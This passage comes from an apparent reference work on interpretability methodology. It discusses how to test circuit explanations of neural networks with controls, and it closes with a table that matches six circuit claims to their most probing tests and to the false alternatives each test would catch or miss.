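People use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and a similar formula measures how often they repair an error. Comparing an explanation with no explanation is a lenient test. Suppose people predict correctly 60% of the time without help and 80% with a circuit explanation. If a plain summary of the model's past answers would have raised them to 78%, then at most two of the 20 points depend on the circuit. A deliberately wrong circuit explanation, equally detailed and plausible, would be an even better control.

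Surprising predictions test a mechanism best. For example, OpenAI's researchers used a circuit to correctly predict bracket errors.

Someone who only wants a repair that works can ignore the mechanism and test the repair itself, but she has to test it under the conditions in which she will use it. Lee and colleagues cite a feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers found in chat-formatted text and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Joshi and colleagues object more generally to a purely practical standard, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues. They argue that success on a substitute task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed at the substitute but fail at the real goal. Claims about what the repair will do in new conditions therefore still depend on the mechanism.

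### The six claims and their most probing tests

The following table is this reference's own assessment, not a result from any of the works discussed. It applies to tests run on new prompts with matched controls. The last column gives one way the claim could pass the test and still be false.

| Claim | Most probing available test | False alternative it would catch | False alternative it would miss |
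|---|---|---|---|
| A component influences the behaviour | Patch it from prompts with the same answer and with a different one, holding known backups fixed | Any foreign activation has the same effect | The influence exists only in states that the patch creates |
| The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Ablate every edge outside it in several ways, and compare it with the network prompt by prompt | Large errors cancel in the average | The circuit can do the task, but the network normally does it another way |
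| Nothing outside the circuit contributes | Search for sets of components whose removal harms the circuit more than the network | A second copy of the mechanism lies outside | Outside components matter only in a combination that the search never tried |
| Every part of the circuit is needed | Remove parts singly and in growing groups, and compare them with useless parts added on purpose | Somebody has padded the circuit with idle parts | The isolated circuit needs the part, but the intact network does not |
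| Each part computes what its label says | Predict the result of swaps between inputs, including swaps that should change nothing, with a simple map fixed in advance | The head passes on a position, not a name | Another account makes the same prediction for every swap |
| The account holds on new prompts | Run the circuit itself on prompts where rival accounts disagree | The circuit works only when the repeated name is in its usual place | The account breaks down on a kind of prompt that nobody thought to try |
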